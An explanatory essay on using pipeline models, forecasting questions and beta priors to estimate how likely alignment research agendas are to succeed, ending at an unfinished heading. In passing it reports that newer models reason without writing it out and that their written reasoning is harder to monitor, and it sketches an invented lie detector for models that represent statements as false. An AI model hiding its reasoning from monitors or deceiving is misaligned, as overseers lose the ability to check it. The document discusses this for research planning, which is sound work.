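# Estimating Stage Success Probabilities for Alignment Research Agendas Without a Track Record

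## What a pipeline model needs and why alignment research cannot readily supply it

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims people intend for them, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's yearly survey, includes in that field technical work that aims to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world.

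Researchers group this work into agendas, which are lines of alignment research with a stated method and goal, though in practice the boundaries are unclear. The survey's *Methodology* page describes a "messy many-to-many relation" between agendas, papers and organisations. The work in an agenda may share a method, an aim, or only a group of collaborators around a leader.

Scalable oversight, for example, is the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot check directly. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, among its topics. Researchers in pragmatic interpretability use lightweight tools for reading a neural network's internal activity to tackle concrete problems such as detecting hidden goals, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025).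 *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time staff are seeking a mathematical theory of which concepts different minds will form when they learn from the same environment. They want people to be able to find those concepts inside an AI and use them to set its goals.

Anyone who funds or joins an alignment research agenda would like to know how likely it is to work, and by when. People in other fields with long, risky projects use a pipeline model to estimate both.

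### The simplest pipeline model

A pipeline model divides an agenda into stages. A stage is a period of work towards one result, and at its end stands a gate, the test that decides whether the agenda moves on. Each stage needs a duration and a transition probability, which is the probability that the agenda passes the gate within a stated time and effort, given that it passed all the earlier gates. With n stages, the probability that the whole agenda succeeds is

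P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and the time it takes, if it passes every gate, is the sum of the durations. The multiplication does not assume that the stages are independent. Each p already takes the earlier passes into account, so the formula is just the chain rule of probability.

Suppose an agenda must produce a theory, then show that it works on a small network, and then show that it works on one of the most capable models. Suppose also that these stages have success probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and take two, three and three years. (All these numbers are invented.) The agenda then has a 12% chance of succeeding, eight years from now. With ten people working throughout, all three stages would take 80 person-years, but each later stage begins only if the one before it succeeds, so the expected effort is 20 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 30 = 47 person-years, or about 390 person-years per success. A rival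 agenda with half the chance of success and a third of the expected effort would be the better choice if the two successes were worth the same.

The durations matter because alignment work has a deadline: it has to be ready before the systems it is for. If there is an even chance that such systems arrive within eight years, the 12% falls to 6%, on the assumption that the arrival date and the agenda's fortunes are unrelated. (They may well be related, since better AI can also speed up the research.)

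Small errors in the inputs compound, so the source of those inputs matters a good deal. Someone who overestimates each of the three probabilities by a fifth will put the chance of success at 21% instead of 12%.

### Why nobody can count past agendas

Drug developers estimate transition probabilities by counting. If n past compounds entered a stage and k of them passed it, k/n is a first estimate of p. This estimate is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases that succeeded.

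Alignment research has very few outcomes to count. The survey sorts the field into about 70 agendas, and Arb Research placed only two entries in the "graveyard" for work known to be inactive: half of FAIR (Meta's long-standing AI research laboratory) and a line of work on the science of evaluations. Even those two are hard to score, because work can stop when the money runs out or the staff leave, as well as when a method fails.

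The closest thing to a scored case is much narrower than a research agenda. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined results of all participants in the company's bug bounty. Anthropic specified a target date of 1 January 2027, a way of judging the result and a level of confidence ("moderate"). Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Although this is a single success on an engineering goal about misuse, with confidence stated in words and the result judged by the company itself, it has the form that a usable record would need.

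Waiting longer would not by itself produce the count, because researchers disagree about what finishing means. A drug's pipeline ends with a regulator's decision. The most important test of an alignment method is whether it keeps a system safe when that system is more capable than its supervisors, and nobody can run that test until such a system exists. Until then, researchers can use proxies, but they disagree about how useful those are. In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth granted that people can invent proxy measures of alignment but expected little from improving on them, comparing this to trying to reach the moon by extending the range of gliders. The pragmatic interpretability researchers take nearly the opposite view and use results on proxy tasks to guide their work. One group could therefore treat an experimental result as a pass when the other considers it irrelevant.

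The boundaries and goals of agendas also change while the work is under way. The survey team split and merged agendas during the review, and the *Methodology* page says that the taxonomy is specific to its year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks to problems it could work on directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding the mechanisms of networks towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

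It's unclear whether the older agenda failed at those two teams, and the answer makes a large difference to any base rate. Of ten hypothetical agendas, two pass a gate, three fail it and five change their goal before reaching it. The success rate is 20% if a change of goal counts as failure, 40% if those cases are excluded, and 70% if each change counts as a pass on the grounds that the team learned what it needed. The choice of rule changes the rate more than several new cases would.

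Another difficulty is that results from older neural networks may not hold for newer ones. Old drug trials remain informative because a compound that was toxic to the human liver twenty years ago is still toxic to it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agenda that relies on reading what a model writes while it thinks could therefore have passed a gate on the older model but might fail the same gate on the newer one. In the comments under *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth raised a subtler worry that a finding about today's networks may remain true of future ones but lose its relevance because the link between a model's text and its effects on the world has changed.

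### What kind of probability is missing

Even if the count existed, it would be a frequency, the share of successes in a long series of similar cases. But the natural abstractions agenda will run once, and a probability for a single case is a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is, measured for instance by the odds at which they would bet. Two people can hold different degrees of belief on the same evidence without either making a mistake in arithmetic. Frequencies constrain such beliefs. Someone who knows that 30 of 100 similar projects passed a gate, and knows nothing else, would not be justified in saying 80%. Alignment research mostly lacks frequencies that could constrain estimates in this way.

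The same probability estimate can also reflect different states of knowledge. One funder puts the chance of passing a gate at 50% because she knows that agendas of this kind pass about half the time. Her remaining uncertainty is chance variation, which studying the agenda won't remove. Another funder also says 50%, but he thinks the approach is either sound, with a 90% chance of passing any given gate, or misconceived, with a 10% chance, and he can't tell which. His uncertainty is mostly about the probability itself.

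The two funders would accept the same bet on one gate, but not on three similar gates in a row. Her chance of three passes is 0.5³, or 12.5%, while his is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. His is higher because he treats a first pass as evidence that the approach is sound, which raises his probability for the second gate to 82%. A second pass raises his probability for the third to 89%. The product formula still holds if he uses these conditional probabilities (0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.365). If he uses 50% for every gate, he understates the agenda's chances almost threefold.

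The difference also affects spending, because the second funder can learn a great deal from a cheap first stage about whether to pay for the rest, while the first funder learns nothing from it about the later gates. Most of the uncertainty about alignment agendas is probably of the second funder's kind, since the disputes are largely about whether an approach is sound at all.

### One researcher's odds, and how they moved

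In place of stage estimates, the field has surveys of alignment experts and an occasional overall probability of success from someone running an agenda. The clearest example is Wentworth's. His 2021 plan was to clear up basic confusions about agency (what it means for a system to have goals and a model of the world) and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them. He gave this "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". His median for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can, was 10 to 15 years, which he described as a gut estimate.

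A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth explained that the 50/50 odds were an outside view, with an allowance for the planning fallacy and for bad surprises. His private inside view was that the work would take about eight years: three for the core theory and five to make the theory work in practice. He therefore gave something like two stages, with a duration for each, but no transition probabilities.

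One could work backwards from the overall 50% to the stage probabilities. If there was a 70% chance that AGI would take longer than eight years, the research would need about a 71% chance of success to reach 50% overall, or roughly 85% at each of the two stages. Those are high figures for a field that the author called preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers did not yet know which questions to ask.

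But the calculation probably isn't fair to him. In the comments under *The Plan*, he said that a large part of the 50/50 came from other people's work playing a central role, and the post itself allowed for quite different paths to the same end. Two independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. His number was closer to the odds that somebody would solve the problem in roughly this way than to the odds for one agenda, and nobody can divide it into stages without knowing how much each route contributed. He also thought partial progress was worth having if time ran short, whereas in the simple model an agenda that fails at the last stage counts for nothing.

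The comments also include a short argument about base rates. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held that MIRI's years of slow progress on the theory of agency should count against the plan at least as much as if MIRI had worked on exactly Wentworth's problem for half as long. He didn't consider this a very large update, since MIRI had averaged only about four publicly visible researchers on the subject over the decade. Counted at half weight, that is about 20 researcher-years of relevant failure. Wentworth had argued that MIRI was mostly not aiming at a general theory of agency, so its record was weak evidence of how hard one would be to find, but by the end of the exchange he accepted most of Garrabrant's account. Even two well-informed people who broadly supported each other's research had to debate how much of a single past case to count.

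Wentworth's estimate first rose slightly, at the end of 2022, even though he had missed a milestone he had hoped to reach by the middle of that year, which was to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments. Theoretical work had gone faster than he expected and practical work somewhat slower. He had also stopped treating human values as the only target worth considering for early systems. By *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), his main route was to make interpretability work robustly, look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target, and point its search process at that target.

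In 2024 Wentworth lowered his odds. He no longer had a firm number, but it was "definitely below 50% now". His reason was that he had largely given up hope that the wider field would settle on a common set of questions and tools and speed up as a result. He did not attribute the drop to the image editor that he and his collaborator David Lorrell had spent three to four months building on their theory, though it did not work well and, worse, taught them little. He reckoned that the two of them needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track, and thought this plausible.

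John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, gave no odds. The main task had become finding the next "foothold" in the theory, and he called that search wide open. One commenter, who had not followed the work closely since mid-2024, objected that progress looked too slow to fit Wentworth's stated beliefs about how close he was.

Over four years, the public record of this agenda contains one rough probability and two revisions to it, a small rise and a larger fall. Wentworth deserves credit for publishing these and for naming the assumption that failed. But the record contains no prediction that anyone could mark right or wrong. The closest is a guess from 2022, at 40% confidence, that within one to two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Wentworth never said what share of researchers, working on what, would count as convergence.

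## Defining stages so that their outcomes can be judged

Wentworth could have turned his guess about convergence into a forecast that someone could score by adding a few words. For example, he could have written that by the end of 2024, more than half of the interpretability papers at one named conference would try to decode a network's internal language, as counted by a named colleague. Some readers would have objected that conference papers are a poor measure of a field's work, but they could all have agreed on whether the forecast came true.

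The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, has piloted this kind of rewriting on research proposals with Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public forecasts. FAS's *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023) explains the method, in which a grantmaker lists the outcomes a project might have and turns them into forecasting questions. An alignment agenda needs questions of this kind at every gate.

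### What to write down for each gate

A gate needs an observable test, a deadline, an assumed level of effort and a named judge. If any of these is missing, people can argue afterwards about what happened.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, contains several attempts at this for alignment agendas. One question is whether anyone will have, by 2025, 2030 or 2050, an interpretability method that systematically predicts whether a large AI model will misbehave. The model must have cost more than $10 million to train, in 2023 money, and the method must work by something like inspecting neurons rather than running the model and watching what it does. This is a fairly good gate, but "systematically" could mean nine times in ten or slightly better than chance, and a panel would have to decide which.

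Another question is whether an AI trained by debate will score 100% on a benchmark of truthfulness. Anyone can check the score, but it is a poor criterion for passing a stage. A single mistake in the answer key could prevent a perfect score even if debate worked well, and a perfect score on short factual questions wouldn't show that debate works on problems too hard for the judge. Making a question more precise often makes it easier to settle but less relevant to what the asker wanted to know. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021), discusses several such flaws in wording and how a question writer might trade one off against another.

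After each of these agenda questions, the list has a second one about how much each extra $10 million spent on the agenda would raise its chance of success. A funder would want to know this, but nobody can score the answers, because the agenda receives only one budget. The practical substitute is to state the budget in the gate. The forecast then assumes that a team of the stated size works for the stated time, and it is void if the money never arrives.

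Without that clause, a forecaster has to guess both whether the method works and whether anyone will fund a test of it. Suppose someone in 2000 had predicted that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The techniques behind AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go that way, could very probably have done it, but the prediction would be scored as wrong if nobody had built the Othello program.

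Tests can also disappear before the deadline. One question on the list relies on RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. The date that counts is when someone builds a model capable of the required score, even if no one submits it. If the ranking shuts down, a panel decides the answer.

### An invented agenda with four gates

The following agenda and all its numbers are invented. A team wants to build a lie detector for language models, a small add-on that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements that the model itself represents as false. Before the work starts, the team and its funder agree on four gates.

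| Gate | Test | Time and effort | Judge | Probability, given earlier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Principle shown in a small model | The detector catches 95% of planted lies, with false alarms on at most 1% of true statements, on topics absent from its training | 18 months, 6 person-years | A second laboratory, which reruns the code | 0.6 |
| 2. Method works near the frontier | The same thresholds, on a model at most a year behind the most capable public one | 24 months, 12 person-years | An outside evaluator | 0.4 |
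| 3. Survival of serious attempts to break it | Three outside teams each spend three months trying to get lies past the detector, and it still catches 80% | 12 months, 8 person-years | A panel of five researchers | 0.3 |
| 4. Adoption by a frontier developer | A company that trains the most capable models publishes a rule under which the detector's result can block a release | 24 months, 4 person-years | The same panel, working from public documents | 0.5 |

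The product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.036, so about one such agenda in 28 would pass all four gates. If every stage took its full time, that agenda would pass the last gate six and a half years after the start.

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary (a detector that catches 94% of lies is hardly a failure), but the team and the funder chose them before seeing any results, so neither can move them to suit the outcome. Gate 3 needs the most care, because a detector could pass just because the attackers didn't try hard. The funder should give the attackers full access to the detector and offer a prize for beating it.

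The detector could pass all four gates and still fail on a system much more capable than its supervisors, as someone who shares Wentworth's low opinion of proxies might object. The 0.036 is only the chance of passing the four gates as stated, so it doesn't account for this possibility.

### Agendas that stop without taking the test

Many agendas will never reach a clear pass or fail. A team may abandon the work while it still has funding. Researchers on another agenda may take over the method and use it for a different goal. Someone else may solve the problem first, or a new kind of model may make the test meaningless.

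It makes sense to record these cases separately because a funder learns something different from each. A method absorbed into other work may still produce results under another name, and one that was overtaken may have been sound. Google DeepMind's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering would probably count as abandonment, with some of the tools absorbed into the pragmatic work, and nobody would have to decide whether the older agenda "failed".

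Suppose the lie-detector agenda, on reaching Gate 2, has a 40% chance of passing the test, 30% of failing it, 15% of being abandoned, 10% of being absorbed and 5% of being overtaken. Counting only agendas that took the test would give a pass rate of 57% (0.40/0.70). The product formula should use 40%, because the funder also pays for agendas that never take the test.

The 57% covers only teams that stayed until the test. It probably overstates how sound such methods are, because teams with poor early results have more reason to give up before then.

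### Panels for questions without a clean test

Some of the most interesting outcomes, such as whether three attacking teams made a serious attempt, have no test that a stranger could run. *AI safety forecasting questions* deals with this by giving many of its questions to a "resolution council", a standing group that would judge them subjectively when the time came.

One of its questions concerns eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it believes. A proposal counts as a success if the named judges consider it more than 90% likely to work. This makes the question answerable, but forecasters must then predict the judges' opinion of a proposal instead of whether it will work. A forecaster who expects the judges to be too generous should give a high probability to a method that he thinks will fail.

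The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on such a question. The Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a large panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments), how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition of AGI is detailed and even covers the cost of running the system compared with human labour, but the outcome still depends on a vote by the group to which the forecasters belong.

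It is easy to mistake a forecast of the panel's vote for a forecast of the event. In an earlier round, the Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI best matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the Institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario. Readers objected, and the Institute corrected the wording (discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The two quantities can differ greatly. If every panelist were sure that exactly 23% would choose the rapid scenario, they would all put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

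For the lie-detector agenda, I would be comfortable with a panel on Gate 3 only under some conditions.

The funder should name the members of the judging panel and its voting rule at the start. The members should have no stake in the method, should not see the forecasts until they have voted, and should be allowed to answer that the evidence is inconclusive.

### Why each probability must assume the earlier passes

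To arrive at the 0.3 for Gate 3, a forecaster has to assume that the detector has already worked on a small model and on one near the frontier, and then estimate how likely it is to withstand attackers. This differs from estimating today, without any results, how likely such a detector is to do so.

The funder who thought an approach was either sound or misconceived would have gone wrong by skipping this step, and a four-gate agenda leaves more room for the same mistake. Suppose that half of all possible worlds are easy for the agenda, with a 0.8 chance at every gate, and half are hard, with a 0.2 chance. Multiplying the unconditional 0.5s gives 0.0625, but the true chance of passing all four is

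½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.206

which is more than three times as high. The conditional probabilities that give the right answer are 0.5, 0.68, 0.76 and 0.79.

The error grows with the number of gates. With eight gates instead of four, the product of the unconditional probabilities is 0.4%, while the true figure is 8.4%, more than twenty times as high.

Dependence can also run the other way. Suppose a detector is either thorough and expensive, with a 0.9 chance of surviving attacks and a 0.1 chance of adoption, or cheap and brittle, with those chances reversed. If the two designs are equally likely, Gates 3 and 4 each have a probability of 0.5 from the start, but the chance of passing both is 0.09, well below the 0.25 that multiplication suggests. A detector that survives the attacks is probably the expensive one, and its chance of adoption falls to 0.18. Positive dependence seems more common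 within an agenda, since the gates mostly test the same underlying idea, but a forecaster should check for trade-offs of this kind. (Separate agendas can depend on one another too, for instance by relying on the same tools.)

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people think that forecasters are so bad at this conditioning that they shouldn't multiply stages at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known version of this argument in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is a little under 2%.

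By the following spring, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky identified three errors behind forecasts like this. People multiply unconditional probabilities, and even those who know to use conditional ones find it hard to update far enough on a success they are only imagining. They also overlook other routes to the outcome. Finally, they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages. To match the markets, a forecaster would have needed something like 90% and 80% for the last two stages, and Yudkowsky pointed out that those numbers would have looked overconfident on their own.

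The second error applies to the lie-detector agenda if its funder's actual goal is adoption. A developer might adopt a detector that attackers had broken, because it was better than nothing. If a broken detector has a 0.2 chance of being adopted, the chance of adoption after Gate 2 is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29. The chance from the start is then about 7%, nearly double the 3.6% for the route through all four gates.

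Yudkowsky used Jeff Kaufman's published breakdown of the chances that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work as his most egregious example of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were already conditional and that the alternative routes people had suggested to him were much less likely than the main one. He also wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he pointed out that people routinely estimate conversion funnels by multiplying the share of people who complete each step, and do much better than by guessing the overall rate.

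Kaufman was right that two examples are very few. They also weren't chosen at random, because people are less likely to remember or write about a candidate who had a 2% chance and lost than a long shot who won. But the funnel is weaker support for multiplication than it looks, because a company counts how many of the people who reached the third step went on to the fourth, so its rates are already conditional. The same is true of drug trials. These cases show that multiplication works with counted rates, but the dispute is about whether it works with guessed probabilities.

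A comment printed with Yudkowsky's post explains why guessing is harder. Kaufman's figures implied roughly a 3% chance that a person's preservation would go well. If it did go well, that would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, that would also make revival more likely. Kaufman would have had to account for this kind of dependence in about thirty separate probabilities.

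### A 0.4% forecast for transformative AGI

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used the method to estimate the chance that transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less, would arrive by 2043. They split the question into ten steps, each conditional on the ones before.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
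| Running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The two forecasters knew about the fallacy and conceded that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small result. They argued that their steps were generic enough to cover the alternative routes, and that they had conditioned properly. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, was far above what they would have estimated without assuming the earlier steps.

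Even so, the result is very sensitive to the ten figures. Their geometric mean is about 58%. Raising it to 79% would make the result 10%, which is 25 times higher, and few people can tell a 58% chance from a 79% chance on questions like these.

Critics in the discussion that followed argued that better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better robots all look like parts of one trend, so success in the first should have greatly raised the probabilities of the others. One critic couldn't tell what event the 70% for war described. War might delay AGI without preventing it, in which case the figure is a discount on the forecast, not the probability of a step. Another noticed that all five derailments lowered the estimate, and added three surprises that could put the world back on the path to AGI. These raised the total to about 14% if each had a 5% chance, and to about 3% if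 each had a 1% chance.

Forecasts in late 2026 are far above 0.4%, although they concern somewhat different events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, with a median date of 2050. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore roughly 20%. The Institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows running costs of up to five times those of human labour. But even without its steps for robots and running costs, the 2023 calculation yields only about 4% by 2043.

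Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, go much further than the experts. In November they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The experts' figures may well be too low, since Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

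The 2043 deadline is still far off, and transformative AGI in the full sense, including robots, could miss it. But 0.4% now looks much too low. The most likely reason is that, as the critics said, the first few steps had a common cause and the conditional probabilities did not rise enough to reflect it.

### How splitting an outcome changes its judged probability

Psychologists have found that dividing an outcome into parts changes how probable people think it is, even when the division adds no information. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built their support theory (1994) on this observation. It holds that people judge an outcome's probability from its description, and that a description naming the outcome's parts brings more possibilities to mind. In one experiment they discussed, experienced car mechanics judged how likely it was that a car's failure to start had a cause other than the battery,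 the fuel system or the engine. Their average answer was 0.22. When the experimenters split these other causes into specific ones, such as the ignition system, the probabilities totaled 0.44.

The same thing can happen with a research agenda. A forecaster who reads a list of eight ways a lie detector could fail will probably rate failure as more likely than one who reads only the word "fail". A list of eight ways to succeed should have the opposite effect.

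A related finding is partition dependence, which Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) attributed to people first spreading probability equally over the outcomes they are shown and then adjusting too little. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect in their studies, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Alignment forecasters have little experience of how agendas turn out, so they are probably quite susceptible to it.

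This is a problem for the advice to record abandonment, absorption and being overtaken as separate outcomes. The starting point for a pass is one half on a form with only "pass" and "not pass", but one fifth on a form with five outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes the four probabilities of the lie-detector agenda, but each stated answer lies 30% (an invented figure) of the way from the belief to the starting point. The forecaster's beliefs give the whole agenda a 3.6% chance of success, but the stated answers give it 4.4% on the two-outcome form and 1.8% on the five-outcome form.

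The number of gates matters for a similar reason. Suppose a gate with a true probability of 0.81 is split into two gates of 0.9 each. With the same 30% pull towards one half, the forecaster gives 0.72 for the single gate but 0.78 for each of the two, which multiply to 0.61, so splitting makes the estimate worse. Splitting helps if the gate's true probability is 0.09 and it is split into two of 0.3, because the single estimate is 0.21 and the split estimate is 0.13. If this simple model is roughly right, multiplying stages lowers the estimate for both likely and unlikely outcomes. This causes a serious underestimate when the outcome is likely, but usefully reduces an overestimate when it is unlikely.

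Some independent evidence suggests that people need such a correction. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble replaced after each draw, to betting on a single red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven-draw bet wins only 48% of the time. People who judge a series of events as a whole seem to anchor on how likely each event is, which would make a plan with several plausible steps look more likely to succeed than it is.

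For the lie-detector agenda, one could therefore sensibly ask forecasters for the probability of passing all four gates before showing them the gates, and then ask for the four conditional probabilities. If the direct answer is 20% and the product is 3.6%, the forecaster should look for the cause. They may have ignored a common factor when giving the conditional probabilities, or overlooked a difficult stage when answering directly. At each gate, the form should ask for the probability of passing first, and then ask the forecaster to divide the remainder among failure, abandonment and the other outcomes. Using the same gates and form for every agenda won't remove these biases, but it should make them more similar across agendas. This helps a funder choosing between two agendas, who needs to know how their probabilities compare more than their absolute level.

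## Starting values when there are no past cases or only a few

Before asking any forecaster, the funder of the lie detector might look at how earlier detectors fared at Gate 3, the three months of attacks by outside teams. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been four and all failed. The drug developers' estimate, k/n, is then zero, and so is the agenda's estimated chance of success, which is the product of the chances at each stage. Four failures are too few to justify that estimate, because if 30% of detectors passed in the long run, four in a row would still fail about one time in four.

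Statisticians avoid the zero by combining the count with a prior, the probability distribution that someone holds before using the evidence.

### The beta distribution

The usual prior for an unknown pass rate p is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its density at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

and its mean is a/(a + b). If the true rate is p, the probability of a record with s passes and f failures is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add up and the new distribution is Beta(a + s, b + f). Updating is therefore just counting. The starting a and b act like passes and failures that the person imagined before seeing any real ones.

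The sum of the beta distribution's two parameters determines how far the evidence can move the estimate. The funder who knew that agendas of her kind pass half the time might start with Beta(500, 500), and four failures would lower her estimate only from 50% to 49.8%. The other funder, who thought an approach was either sound or misconceived, went from 50% to 82% after one pass and 89% after two, which corresponds to starting with Beta(0.28, 0.28).

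### Laplace, Jeffreys and Haldane

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable the next sunrise is for someone who knows only that the sun has risen on every day so far. He started from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that the next case succeeds is then the average of p, weighted by how well each value accounts for the record:

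∫ p · pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ dp = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

The integral in the denominator, taken from 0 to 1, equals s! f!/(s + f + 1)!. Replacing s with s + 1 gives the numerator, and dividing the two gives the fraction on the right, which is Laplace's rule of succession.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1, which suits events that nearly always or nearly never happen. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), adds no imagined cases, so the posterior mean is the observed frequency.

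| Prior | No cases | None of four | One of four | None of forty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.024 |
| Jeffreys | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| Haldane | undefined | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The choice of prior hardly matters after one success in four attempts, but it matters a good deal when there are no successes. More failures don't make it matter less, because the estimate from the uniform prior approaches twice the estimate from the Jeffreys prior. The choice matters even more for the expected number of attempts before a success, which can be infinite. A short record also leaves the pass rate very uncertain. After four failures, someone who started from the uniform prior can be 95% sure only that the pass rate is below 45%.

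The Haldane prior is useless for a gate that nobody has passed. The other two priors start at 50%, which is higher than most people would estimate for an ambitious research project facing a hard test.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faced the same problem when he estimated when AGI would arrive for Open Philanthropy. He treated each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI but didn't. As Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains, the model assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

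But someone applying the rule in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten. Worse, the ten-year figure depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

Davidson kept the beta distribution and replaced Laplace's starting values with ones that reflect a little knowledge. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, a number of virtual successes (the a in Beta(a, b)), a start date and a definition of a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

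1/(N + n/v)

To choose v, Davidson imagined starting with a 1/100 chance of AGI per year and then seeing 100 years of failure. With v = 0.1 the chance falls to 1/1100, which he found far too large a drop, and with v = 10 it falls only to 1/110, which he found too small. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. For the first-trial probability, he looked at other ambitious technologies and at mathematical conjectures, and settled on 1/300 per year, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all these arguments fairly weak. With one virtual success (v = 1), a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 50% chance of AGI within the first 299 years of trying, and a 4% chance by 2036.

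The start date is when failures begin to count. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate from 12% to 19% if the first-trial probability is 1/50, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% if that probability is 1/300, because someone who expected a long search learns little from 44 extra years of failure.

The definition of a trial matters more.

| A trial is | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
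|---|---|---|---|---|
| a calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For researcher-years, Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same estimate as before. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials, and the central estimate doubled. The 15% is higher partly because computation was growing faster still, and partly because Davidson gave half the weight to models with a recent start date. He then averaged over the definitions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%, with 1% and 18% as his extremes.

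The same choice arises with MIRI's work on the theory of agency, which Garrabrant weighted as about 20 researcher-years of relevant failure. If the first researcher-year had a 1/100 chance of success, with one virtual success, the 20 failures lower this to 1/120. That is a fall of a sixth, which fits his view that the update was not very large. If we count in calendar years instead, a team of four would start at 1/25, and ten years of failure at half weight would lower that to 1/30, also a fall of a sixth.

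The two methods give different forecasts. If forty people work on the problem for the next five years, their chance of success is 63% when counting by researcher-years and 15% when counting by calendar years. Counting by researcher-years assumes that forty people achieve ten times as much as four, while counting by calendar years assumes that they achieve no more than four. Davidson's definition by percentage growth is a compromise, because each extra researcher-year counts for less as the total grows.

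### Objections to the model

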